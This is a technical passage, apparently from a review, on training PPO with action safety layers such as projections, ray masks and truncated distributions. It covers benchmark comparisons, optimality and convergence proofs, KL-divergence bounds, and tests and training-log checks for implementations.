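On the quadrotors, random replacement did about as well as the more elaborate methods. Masking had a clear advantage on Seeker and Walker2D. Unrestricted PPO scored only 1 on Walker2D because the first violation ended the episode. With the power limit removed, PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions would have met the limit. The ray mask's return was about 11% lower than that score, a difference well within the spread between runs.

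The truncated policy treated Z as constant, which Stolz and colleagues suggest may explain its slightly slower convergence. It was also the slowest to run. On Walker2D, which has six action components, training would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 0.35 hours for plain PPO, 0.56 for the generator mask and 0.96 for the ray mask.

### Direct comparisons with projection

The experiments in *Excluding the Irrelevant* did not include a projection. Walter and colleagues compared a safe action distribution with a projection, using PPO on the three tasks described earlier. The returns again exclude failed runs.

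| Task | Return, projection | Return, linear rays | Failed runs, projection | Failed runs, rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −10 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | −402 | −379 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −2,293 | −339,006 | 3 | 0 |

The quadrotor results are too close to rank the methods. On the battery task, ray scaling did far worse than both projection and PPO without a safety layer. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the weaker gradient along the rays. Their settings may have added to the problem, because they tuned them for PPO without a safety layer, and shrinking every action changes the effective exploration noise and learning rate. *Excluding the Irrelevant* tuned each method separately. On the pendulum, the ray mask took 8.1 times as much computing time as unprotected PPO, compared with 4.5 times for projection, mostly because the program had to compute a centre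 in each state.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski et al., 2026) applies ray scaling to a robot arm whose policy was trained without it. The scaling is centred on the arm's current position, so the mask slows the arm near obstacles but stops it only if the policy proposes no movement. In 200 simulated attempts to move a can between cluttered bins, the arm succeeded 66% of the time with the ray mask and 73% without protection. It succeeded 53% of the time with RAIL, a safeguard that corrects only action sequences that would lead to a collision. The ray mask changed actions at 54% of time steps and RAIL at 22.5%, so frequent small changes can reduce performance less than rare large ones. The two methods also define safety differently, and RAIL's simplified robot model may account for part of its lower success rate.

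### Choosing between them

A safe distribution helps PPO mainly by keeping a learning signal where a projection loses it. In the running example with a mean of 3, the gradient for the mean is 0.047 under truncation and 0.00003 under projection. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes about six samples under truncation and 66,000 under projection. Linear rays keep a signal only while proposals stay within the actuator range. If that range ends at 2, their gradient at a mean of 2 is 0.30, compared with 0.02 for projection.

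Without a pile-up of actions at the limit, the policy earns less reward when the best action lies there. The original policy, with a mean of 0.9, executes an average action of 0.75 with projection, 0.56 with truncation and 0.34 with linear rays. Training can close these gaps by moving the mean outwards and shrinking the noise. In tasks such as balancing, where the best actions lie well inside the safe set, avoiding the boundary is an advantage.

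Projection requires less knowledge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues distinguish projection, which works directly from the constraints, as in a predictive filter, from methods that need an explicit description of the set, often with its centre or boundary points. Ray scaling needs a centre from which every straight line to a safe action stays inside the set. All convex sets and some non-convex ones have such a centre.

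Safe distributions also fail when the safe set shrinks to a single action. For the car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, full braking is the only safe action. Z is then zero, so the truncated density does not exist, and a ray mask is no longer invertible because it sends every proposal to the same point. A program that stores the proposal and treats the ray mask as part of the environment still computes a valid gradient in such states, but a truncated policy needs a separate rule for them.

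## Conditions for stable training and for an optimal safe policy

When PPO records proposed actions, it trains in the filtered environment, which includes the safety layer. For stable training, this environment needs fixed rules and bounded rewards, like an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The best policy in this environment may or may not be the best safe policy, depending on how many safe actions the layer blocks.

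### Conditions on the layer and the environment

For a given proposal u, the layer's output must not depend on the policy's parameters θ, because PPO's gradient leaves out any effect of θ on the layer. The predictive layer that Gros and colleagues simulated meets this condition. It plans ten steps ahead and adds a predicted running cost, but this cost contains no policy parameters.

Replacing each unsafe proposal with the policy's mean action breaks the condition. In the running example, that replacement is 0.9, which is safe. Raising the mean shifts the proposals and also raises the replacement action. PPO's gradient with respect to the mean includes only the first effect, so it is 0.50 instead of the true 0.92.

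The layer must also stay the same while PPO collects a batch and trains on it. PPO corrects for changes in the policy through the importance ratio, but not for changes in the layer. Suppose the limit drops from 1 to 0.5 after data collection. The stored rewards still give a gradient of 0.58 for the mean, but the correct value is now 0.21 because the new limit leaves only 21% of proposals unchanged. The critic is also out of date because the average reward has fallen from 0.75 to 0.44.

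Learned safety layers change during training, so their updates have to alternate with PPO's. Zhang and colleagues hold the filter's parameters fixed during each PPO update and train the filter separately on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. The buffer keeps unsafe and near-boundary transitions, which helps the filter retain what it learned from them after the policy stops visiting those states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter schedule. Its filter first trains on data from a learned dynamics model, and the control policy trains under the filter only after the filter passes an evaluation.

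A learned safety layer may change between batches, but it must change slowly enough for the critic to adapt. The layer's errors also affect what the policy learns. If the layer wrongly accepts an unsafe action that earns a high reward, PPO makes that action more likely.

The layer's output should depend only on quantities the critic receives. A layer that limits how far an action may move from the previous one can break this rule. With a limit of 0.1 per step, a proposal of 0.9 becomes 0.3 if the last action was 0.2, but goes through unchanged if the last action was 0.8. A critic that doesn't receive the last action predicts the same value in both cases, and the error carries over into the advantages.

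Adding the previous action to the critic's inputs removes this error. The policy doesn't need this input for the gradient to stay valid, because the score still averages zero for every combination of observation and previous action. But without it, the policy can't adapt its proposals to the current limit. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to play against each other and gives the policy the same observations as the filter. Each player learns with its own PPO inside the filtered environment, without a correction penalty. The opponents also learn, so the environment changes even with a fixed filter. To stabilise training, the paper sometimes draws opponents from a pool of earlier policies.

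Every episode must start in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that outside the largest set of such states, no policy that chooses actions from the current state alone can be certain to avoid failure. The car that starts 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s crashes even under full braking, so no safety layer can protect it. If the layer brakes fully anyway, every proposed action has the same result and PPO learns nothing from the episode.

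Rewards must be bounded, because otherwise the expected return may be infinite and a few extreme samples can dominate an update. Strictly speaking, the running example breaks this condition, because the reward equals the executed action and Gaussian proposals have no lower limit. Clipping proposals to the actuator's range bounds the reward. It also bounds a squared correction penalty, which is otherwise unbounded too, but a penalty computed from clipped proposals stops growing once a proposal is outside the range.

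### When the best filtered policy is the best safe policy

Oh and colleagues start from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. Let Ω be the largest control-invariant set that contains no failure state. An action is safe in a state s of Ω if every possible next state also lies in Ω. Their ideal filter has two properties:

1. For every proposal, it executes a safe action.
2. If the proposal is already safe, it executes the proposal unchanged.

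Such a filter is the least restrictive possible because it intervenes only when an action could take the system out of Ω. The definition covers both projections and action-triggered backup controllers, since the replacement doesn't have to be the closest safe action.

The theorem compares two problems. In the first, a policy may propose anything and the filter corrects it. In the second, a policy may choose only safe actions, and there is no filter. For each problem, the Bellman operator takes an estimate V of the value of future states and returns the value of choosing the best action now:

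filtered: max over all u of { r(s, P(s, u)) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, P(s, u) ] },

safe actions only: max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] }.

The first expression depends on u only through the executed action P(s, u). By the first property, that action is always safe. By the second, every safe action can occur, since the policy only has to propose it. Both maxima therefore run over the same set of actions, and the two operators are identical. (If no single action attains the maximum, a supremum takes its place.)

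With bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1, each application of the operator shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by at least the factor γ. Repeated application therefore converges to a single optimal value function, which is the same for both problems. A policy also earns the same return in the filtered environment as on the real system with the filter on. So if its return in the filtered environment is within ε of the optimum, the actions it executes on the real system earn a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

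The proof uses the second property only to show that every safe action can occur. A linear ray mask changes safe proposals but can still produce every action in a convex safe set, so the optimal values are equal in that case too.

Markgraf and colleagues' equivalence result compares the same layer in two places, so it doesn't measure how much the layer itself reduces performance. Oh and colleagues show that the least restrictive layer doesn't reduce performance at all. This holds only if the layer stays on after training, because Yang and colleagues found that a policy can come to depend on it.

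By the same theorem, an algorithm that converges on every ordinary problem with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. The proof assumes that the algorithm's other requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there. This can fail in practice, as in the running example with a mean of 3, where the action taken is almost always the limit.

### The cost of an over-restrictive filter

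Most practical safe sets are smaller than Ω because of safety margins, convex approximations or short planning horizons. The proof still works for a smaller invariant set, but the result is only the best policy among those that stay inside that set.

In the simplest case, the lost reward is proportional to the margin. If an engineer sets the running example's limit to 0.9 instead of 1, the best reward falls by 10%. In a task that repeats this choice at every step with γ = 0.99, the best discounted return falls from 100 to 90.

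A small safety margin can also rule out a whole strategy. Suppose a robot 0.8 m wide can reach its goal in 10 steps through a gap 1 m wide, or in 60 steps by going around. It earns a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the filter keeps 9 cm clear on each side, the robot can use the gap, and the best return is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If it keeps 11 cm clear, the robot no longer fits, and the best return falls to 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. Further training can't recover the difference, because the filter corrects every action that would take the robot into the gap. The learning curve would still look like that of a run that converged successfully.

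### Experiments on Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Both tasks use a simulated car with two independently driven wheels. In Goal, the car must reach a target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, its reward increases with its speed along a circle, and it must again stay inside a wall.

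Two filters were built from a trained fallback policy and a trained network that estimates how safe a state is. The value-based filter runs the fallback policy when the network's estimate indicates danger. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car comes almost to a standstill within those steps, since a stationary car stays safe.

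The comparison included CPO and an unfiltered policy whose episodes ended at the first violation. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in its network, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

On Goal, both filtered policies and the unfiltered policy reached about the same return, while CPO needed much longer training to match them. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that high speed near the wall causes many violations in this task, so the filter prevents much useless exploration.

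These results agree with the theorem but don't test its main claim directly. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so the experiments show only that the filtered policies did at least as well as the alternatives. The violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies took. The rollout-based filter's guarantee depends on an accurate simulator, which is easy to provide when the task is a simulation.

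The evidence for PPO with projection is even more indirect, because all the filtered policies were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and both filters replace the proposed action with a fallback instead of projecting it onto the safe set.

### What the convergence proofs for PPO cover

Applying the theorem to PPO requires a proof that PPO finds a nearly optimal policy in the filtered environment. Existing proofs for PPO's standard update show only that the gradient of the return becomes small, which can happen at a good policy, a poor local optimum or a plateau.

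Besides the finite set of actions and the bounded score mentioned earlier, Döring and colleagues assume finitely many states, bounded rewards and a score that changes smoothly with θ. If PPO collected the data at θ₀, the bias of its clipped gradient at θ is then at most R‖θ − θ₀‖, where

R = B²r_max · ( 8Tγ/(1 − γ)³ + 2T(1 + 1/ε)/(1 − γ) ).

Here B bounds the score, r_max bounds the rewards, T is the episode length and ε is the clipping range.

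If G bounds the size of each gradient and η is the learning rate, the parameters have moved by at most ηkG after k steps, so the bias is at most RηkG. Averaging the square of this bias over a cycle of K steps gives the second term of their bound for exact gradients:

smallest ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6,

where C is the number of cycles and Δ₀ is the initial distance from the best return. More steps per cycle shrink the first term and enlarge the second, so reusing data pays off when the learning rate is small.

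This bound explains the trade-off but doesn't help in choosing settings, because with T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, R is about 8 billion times B²r_max. With sampled data, the finite batch and the critic's bias each add an error that doesn't vanish with more training. The proof also replaces PPO's asymmetric clipping with a symmetric rule that drops every sample whose ratio leaves the permitted interval.

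Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyse the standard clipping rule together with a critic that learns at the same time. Their assumptions are stricter in other ways, requiring a minimum probability for every relevant action, a critic that can represent the true values, and advantages that are not normalised. They also limit how far the policy may move during a cycle.

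Under suitable settings, the average squared gradient and the critic's average squared error both fall in proportion to the number of updates to the power −2/5. Reducing them tenfold therefore takes about 316 times as many updates, and roughly 3,200 times as many fresh trajectories because the batches have to grow too.

The analysis gives a reason not to make the clipping range ε very small. For a fixed limit κ on policy change, the bound on the clipping bias is proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², so lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the last factor from 36 to 121. The actual bias may not increase, because this is only an upper bound.

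Neither analysis covers Gaussian policies, whose score is unbounded. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves convergence to a point with zero gradient for Gaussian distributions with fixed covariance. But it assumes exact expectations instead of samples, and its Gaussian generates candidate actions for a planner.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) gave the first proof that a variant of PPO with clipping reaches a globally optimal policy. According to Su and colleagues' comparison, this variant uses an optimisation method called mirror descent to calculate an improved policy, then fits a neural network to it. Standard PPO instead takes gradient steps on minibatches.

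### Whether the proofs survive a safety layer

These assumptions still hold with a safety layer if the program records proposed actions and the layer meets the conditions above. The filtered reward r(s, P(s, u)) has the same bounds as the original reward. The score and the minimum probability depend only on the distribution of u, which the layer doesn't change.

The safety layer doesn't have to be continuous. Döring and colleagues derive the smoothness of J(θ) from the bounds on the rewards and the score, without assuming that rewards vary smoothly with actions. Even if the executed action jumps from one side of an obstacle to the other, the expected return changes smoothly with θ because the policy's probabilities change smoothly with θ.

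The assumption most at risk is that the critic is accurate. If the safety layer has memory that is missing from the critic's inputs, the critic cannot represent the true values. Even without hidden memory, values can change abruptly where the layer starts to intervene, which makes them harder for a network to fit.

Action aliasing creates plateaus, which make the proofs' conclusions less useful. In the earlier case where the reward is minus the executed action and the mean is 3, the squared gradient for the mean is only about 10⁻⁹. This policy would meet a convergence theorem's criterion for success, although it earns nearly the worst reward the layer allows.

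PPO is therefore not guaranteed to reach the optimum in Oh and colleagues' theorem. A correction penalty can restore a gradient on such plateaus, but it changes the objective, so the theorem no longer applies directly.

### Limiting changes in proposed and executed actions

PPO's predecessor, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), limits how far each update can change the policy. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

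KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[ log π₀(u | s) − log π(u | s) ], with u drawn from π₀,

averaged over the visited states. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same. PPO's clipping doesn't enforce a strict limit of this kind, so many programs end a cycle early once the measured divergence passes a threshold. Su and colleagues caution that such a measurement does not by itself guarantee the limit their proof needs.

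With a safety layer, the program measures the divergence between distributions of proposed actions, but the change in executed actions is what matters for the equipment. The data processing inequality connects the two. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states it for any fixed rule, deterministic or random, that turns one variable into another: applying the same rule to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. In a given state the safety layer is such a rule, so a limit on the divergence between proposed actions also limits the divergence between executed actions.

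Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to at most √(KL/2). *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses it to bound how much worse an updated policy can perform. In the running example, moving the mean from 0.9 to 1.0 gives a KL divergence of 0.02, so no probability can change by more than 0.1. The probability of executing exactly 1.0 rises from 0.42 to 0.50, which is within this bound.

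Part of the limit goes to changes that have no effect on the system. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the size of such a gap from the chain rule for KL divergence. Applied to a safety layer, the chain rule gives

KL between proposals = KL between executed actions + average KL between the proposals behind each executed action.

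In the running example, an executed action below 1 can come from only one proposal, so it adds nothing to the last term. The executed action 1.0 can come from any proposal of 1 or more, and shifting probability among those proposals counts toward the limit without changing the executed action. The table shows the effect of raising the mean by 0.1, with the standard deviation fixed at 0.5.

| Change in the mean | KL between proposals | KL between executed actions | Share without effect |
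|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 14% |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 88% |
| 3.0 to 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.000009 | 99.95% |

The limit is therefore conservative but can slow recovery. If each cycle allows a divergence of 0.02, moving the policy's mean from 3 back to 1 takes 20 cycles, even with a perfect gradient. The first few cycles hardly change the executed actions.

The inequality holds only if both policies use the same layer. Suppose the policy doesn't change but the layer's limit drops from 1 to 0.5. The divergence between proposals is zero, but the divergence between the old and new executed actions is infinite, because the system previously executed exactly 1.0 in 42% of cases and now never does. An early-stopping rule based on proposals would not detect this change, so a program with a learned layer should separately measure how much each layer update changes the executed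 actions.

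## Testing an implementation and reading its training logs

If the code uses the proposed action where it should use the executed one, or the reverse, it still runs, and the reward may even rise. A few short tests before a long training run catch most of these mistakes, and the right log entries show many of the problems that appear later.

### The complete loop

The comments show which action each line uses.

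```
repeat for each cycle:
    π₀ ← π, buffer ← empty
    for each step:
        u ← sample from π₀(· | s)              # sampling: u
        logp₀ ← log π₀(u | s)                  # density: u
        a ← P(s, u)                            # correction: u in, a out
        r, s′, end ← system.step(a)            # reward, next state: a
        r_w ← r − w‖u − a‖²                    # penalty: u and a
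        buffer.add(s, u, logp₀, r_w, V(s), end)    # buffer: u
        log(r, u − a, solver status)           # diagnostics: u and a
        s ← s′, or a safe starting state if end
    Â, returns ← advantage estimation(buffer)  # neither
    for each epoch and minibatch:
        ρ ← exp(log π(u | s) − logp₀)          # ratio: u
        loss ← −mean(min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â)) + critic loss
        take a gradient step on loss

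evaluation, at each step:
    μ ← mean of π(· | s)                       # no sampling
    a ← P(s, μ)                                # evaluation: μ in, a out
    r, s′, end ← system.step(a)                # report r without penalty
```

Stable-Baselines3, a maintained open-source library, already collects its data this way. It clips each sampled action to the declared action range, sends the clipped action to the environment, and stores the unclipped action with its log-probability (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*).

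This clipping affects the correction penalty, because a safety layer written as an environment wrapper receives the clipped proposal. Suppose the declared range in the running example is −2 to 2. A proposal of 3 reaches the wrapper as 2, so with w = 1 the penalty is 1 instead of 4. A proposal of 5 gets the same penalty, as does any other proposal above 2, so the penalty gives the policy no signal to reduce the proposals that are furthest from the safe set. One solution is to declare a much wider range to the library and put the real actuator limits inside the projection.

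Reward preprocessing can do similar damage. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes a common wrapper that rescales rewards and then clips them, usually to between −10 and 10. With those limits, all penalties that push the rescaled reward below −10 have the same effect, so a squared penalty becomes constant for proposed actions far from the safe set.

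### Testing the layer

The first two tests come from Oh and colleagues' definition of a perfect filter. All five require only the layer and a simulator.

1. Draw many states and proposals, including proposals far outside the safe set. Every corrected action must satisfy the constraints to within the solver's tolerance.
2. Draw safe proposals. The layer must return them unchanged.
3. Correct each proposal twice. The second correction must change nothing. This exposes a slack penalty that is too weak: with a slack weight of 1, the running example's layer turns 2.2 into 1.2, and a second pass turns 1.2 into 1.0.
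4. Check that the result is the closest safe action. For a convex safe set, (u − a)ᵀ(x − a) must be zero or negative for every safe action x.
5. Start the simulator in safe states and propose the most dangerous action at every step, such as full acceleration towards the wall. The system must stay safe for the whole episode.

The fourth test detects an error that the first three miss. With the limits a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2 and a₂ ≤ 0.9, a faulty layer that makes both limits hold with equality turns (2, 1) into (0.2, 0.9). That action is safe, and a second correction does not change it. But for the safe action x = (1.6, 0.2), the product is 1.8 × 1.4 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.45, which is positive, so the layer fails the fourth test.

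The fifth test detects safety layers that check only one step ahead. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends random actions for debugging a new environment, but random accelerations mostly cancel out, so the car may never approach the wall fast enough to reveal the fault.

Some layers fail certain tests by design. A ray mask changes safe proposals, and a backup controller doesn't choose the closest safe action.

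### Testing the PPO update

A useful first check is to replace P with a function that returns u unchanged. With the same random seed, training must then produce exactly the same numbers as a run without the wrapper. ICLR Blog Track recommends this kind of seeded comparison between two implementations and describes a bug found this way.

The next test is to collect one batch with the real layer and compute the importance ratios before the first gradient step. They must all equal 1, apart from rounding. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* has a comment to this effect beside the line that computes the ratio. If the ratios differ from 1 only at corrected steps, the program has probably overwritten u with a. If they also differ at uncorrected steps, the layer isn't the cause. Dropout or batch normalisation may be, since Stable-Baselines3 switches these to evaluation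 mode while it collects data and to training mode for the update.

The shape of each array also needs checking. Subtracting an array of shape (64, 1) from one of shape (64) produces 4,096 numbers without raising an error. The ratio test catches this mistake in the log-probabilities but not in the critic's loss.

A program that stores the executed action a with the log-probability of a also passes the ratio test. This can be a design choice or a mistake. Hamilton and colleagues included this version in their comparison as a way to give the policy information about the layer's corrections. The simplest way to detect it is to look for unsafe actions in the buffer. In the running example, about 4,200 of 10,000 stored actions should exceed 1. If none do, the buffer holds executed actions.

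The gradient provides an independent check. A tester can collect 10,000 one-step episodes of the running example, compute the PPO loss once over the whole buffer, and differentiate it with respect to the mean. The loss is the negative of the objective, so the derivative should be close to −0.58 if the program scores u, as derived earlier, and −0.42 if it scores a.

The number of samples needed depends on the noise. A single sample's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.92 in the correct version and 0.94 in the wrong one, so the standard error after n samples is about 0.93/√n. A threshold of 0.50 is roughly 0.08 from both expected values, which is two standard errors for about 600 samples and more than eight for 10,000. A test with 600 samples would misclassify the implementation about once in 40 runs, and one with 10,000 would almost never do so.

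Three settings can spoil the comparison:

- An untrained critic shifts the wrong version's result, so fix the baseline at 0.747.
- Normalising the advantages divides them by their standard deviation, 0.325. The two expected values become 1.78 and 1.30.
- Many programs rescale any gradient whose norm exceeds 0.5. If the mean and σ are the only parameters, this turns a correct 0.58 into 0.41, which looks just like the bug. If the program learns log σ instead, as Stable-Baselines3 does, the result is 0.47. Read the derivative before this step.

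The last test trains on the running example with σ fixed at 0.5 and a reward penalty of w = 1. The mean should settle near 1.05. If the buffer holds executed actions instead of proposals, the mean settles near 1.44, because the score of a barely depends on how far a proposal overshoots the limit. This run also checks the penalty's sign and scale, which the gradient test without a penalty cannot do. It is short enough to run automatically after every code change. Stable-Baselines3 maintainer araffin describes a similar performance test that trains PPO on a simple balancing task with a capped budget.

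### Corrections and exploration

Standard PPO logs don't cover the safety layer, so the program also has to log the share of steps corrected, the size of the corrections, and the distance of the policy's mean from the safe set. In the running example, with σ at 0.5, these three measurements change as follows.

| Mean | Steps corrected | Average correction, all steps | Distance of the mean from the safe set | Distance divided by σ |
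|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 2.00 | 2 | 4 |

The share of corrected steps hardly changes between the last two rows, although the learning signal falls by a factor of about 700. The last column shows the difference clearly, and for a single linear limit, values of 2 or more in it are a warning sign, whether the mean has moved outwards or σ has shrunk.

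A good policy with some exploration noise may need corrections at half of its steps if the best action lies on the limit. But the share of corrected steps does show how much the safety layer, rather than the policy, is controlling the system. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy normally chooses both a control input and the time until the next one. When that time was fixed, the safety layer on a pendulum task intervened at 80.6% of steps, and the system was in effect running on a conventional linear controller. Markgraf and colleagues plot interventions beside the return during training, which makes such cases easy to spot.

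The standard deviation should have a separate curve for each action component. Stable-Baselines3 logs only the average over components, which can change little when one component stops exploring. A steady decline is normal as the policy improves, but a sudden drop early in training may come from storing the action a or from a large correction penalty.

### Ratios, divergence and the critic

The clipped share and the KL divergence measure how far an update moves the policy. In the running example, moving the mean from 0.9 to 1.0 produces a KL divergence of 0.02 and puts 31% of ratios outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Stable-Baselines3 counts all such ratios in its clipped share, including those whose gradient PPO keeps, so the share can overstate how many samples have dropped out of the update.

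Averaging the clip fraction over a whole update can hide a wrong ratio. If the program mixes the densities of a and u, 26% of samples in the running example fall outside the clipping interval before the policy has changed. An average near 26% would not look suspicious, because the sample PPO log in Stable-Baselines3's *Logger* shows 24.3%. The first minibatch of each cycle therefore needs its own log entry, which should be 0.

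ICLR Blog Track reports that the approximate KL divergence generally stays below 0.02 and treats much higher values as a sign of a bug. The same sample log shows 0.038, so the 0.02 figure is a rough guide. The usual estimate is the average of (ρ − 1) − log ρ. In the running example, this estimate has no finite expected value when computed with the mixed ratio, and a first pass over 2,048 samples typically gives around 0.5. If the program also stops early at high divergence, it may stop before its first gradient step in every cycle, so that the policy never changes.

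The divergence also includes changes that the layer cancels. Logging the average distance between the old and new means after passing both through P, over every state in the batch, shows how much change reaches the equipment. If this distance stays near zero while the proposals keep changing, those changes are happening outside the safe set and don't affect the system.

The usual measure of the critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a constant prediction. Explained variance ignores any error that is the same in every state, so the log needs a separate entry for the average error. If nearly all returns are equal, as with a mean of 3 in the running example, explained variance doesn't show how good the critic is.

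It also helps to log the critic's average error separately for states where the mean lies inside and outside the safe set. Both should be near zero. A lasting error in only one group suggests the layer has memory the critic doesn't receive, or has changed since the critic last adapted. Splitting by whether the layer corrected the sampled action would be misleading. In the running example, corrected proposals earn 0.25 more than average even when the critic is perfect.

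The log should include the solver's result at every step (solved, no safe action, iteration limit reached, slack used, or fallback executed) and the largest remaining constraint violation. If the layer executes the policy's proposed action when the solver fails, without reporting the failure, the reward curve looks the same as if the layer were working.

### Common failures

| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing check | Remedy |
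|---|---|---|---|
| First ratios differ from 1, only on corrected steps | Program overwrites u with a | The error disappears when P returns u unchanged | Store u |
| First ratios differ from 1 on uncorrected steps too | Dropout, batch normalisation or changed input scaling | The error remains when P returns u unchanged | Use the same network mode and scaling in both phases |
| Ratios start at 1, but σ shrinks unusually fast | Buffer holds a, or the penalty is too large | Look for unsafe actions in the buffer | Store u, or reduce w |
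| Policy never changes, and every cycle stops early | Wrong ratio triggers the KL limit | KL is high before the first gradient step | Correct the ratio and keep the limit |
| Return is flat, and the layer corrects nearly every step | Action aliasing | Gradients from two halves of a batch point in unrelated directions | Add a correction penalty |
| Penalty has no effect on distant proposals | Action or reward clipping | Compare u in the buffer with the proposal the wrapper receives | Widen the declared ranges |
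| Few corrections, but the return is too low | Penalty too large, or safe set too small | Train with a tenth of w, then with looser limits in simulation | Reduce w, or enlarge the safe set |
| Control input oscillates near a limit | Chattering | Plot u and a against time | Raise w, or compare several planned actions in a predictive filter |
| Violations with the layer on | Solver failure, slack or model error | Sort violations by solver status and compare predicted with actual next states | Repair the fallback, or tighten the limits |
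| Test return is far below training return | Test environment lacks the layer or the input scaling | Replay one training state in both environments | Use the same wrappers |

The fifth row compares gradient directions because the gradient's size doesn't reveal the problem. Small batches give unrelated directions even in healthy runs, so the check needs tens of thousands of samples.

### Measuring the trained policy

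A PPO policy explores during training, so its training return usually understates how well it can perform. If the deployed controller will use the mean action, the test should pass that action through the safety layer and execute the result. In the running example, the original policy's return is then 0.9, compared with an average of 0.75 during training. If the controller will sample actions, the test should sample them too.

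The reported return must not include the correction penalty. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* warns that wrappers that change the reward also change the evaluation result, unless a Monitor wrapper records the original reward. The simplest arrangement is to wrap the original environment directly in the Monitor, then wrap both in the safety layer. The Monitor then receives the action a and records the reward r before the outer wrapper subtracts the penalty.

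Each policy should be tested with the layer and, in simulation, again without it from the same starting states. Return alone isn't enough for the second test, because a policy may get a higher return without the layer by breaking the limits. Results should be kept separate for each training seed, because Hamilton and colleagues found that some seeds produced policies that depended on the layer while others, with identical settings, did not. Yun and colleagues switched off the layer for only one policy, the one that tracked its path best among ten seeds, so their result shows that complete dependence can occur but not how often.

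The right test for ranking training methods depends on whether the safety layer will stay on in operation. Hamilton and colleagues ranked methods by performance without the layer, and PPO trained with a penalty for violations and no layer was consistently among the best. Among the versions trained with a layer, storing u and penalising interventions worked best. The result for PPO trained without a layer matters less for a system whose layer stays on, because that method allows violations during training.

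Violations during training and testing should be counted separately, and the training count should include any that occurred while collecting data for the safety layer or training it. Even if a test of 100 independent episodes has no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3% per episode at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

### Seeds and fair comparisons

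Hamilton and colleagues cite work that calls for at least five seeds per setting. ISIR's *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of university lecture slides, gives 15 seeds as generally enough. It recommends Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. Markgraf and colleagues used seven seeds and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, with a 95% confidence interval.

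The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. With 15 seeds per method, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation. In the simulated drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, confirming the best filtered policy's 4-point lead would take about 190 seeds per method if all the variation came from the training seeds. Some of the variation came from the starting states, so testing every policy from the same states and averaging the results within each seed would reduce the number needed.

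More seeds don't help if the comparison is unfair. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published results from the original code, they found three recurring problems:

- Only the safe method started its episodes from easier states.
- The unprotected method had to keep learning after failures that no real system could recover from, such as a crash.
- Only the safe method had tuned settings.

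Once they corrected for these, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

The first problem affects the drone comparison too. The baselines trained without safe resets, so their much higher violation counts cannot be attributed only to the lack of a filter. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested every combination of their three changes, which separates the effects. Markgraf and colleagues avoided the third problem by tuning every algorithm without a safety layer and reusing those settings with one, though this may put the filtered versions at a disadvantage. The fairest design gives each method the same starting states, episode-ending rule and tuning budget.
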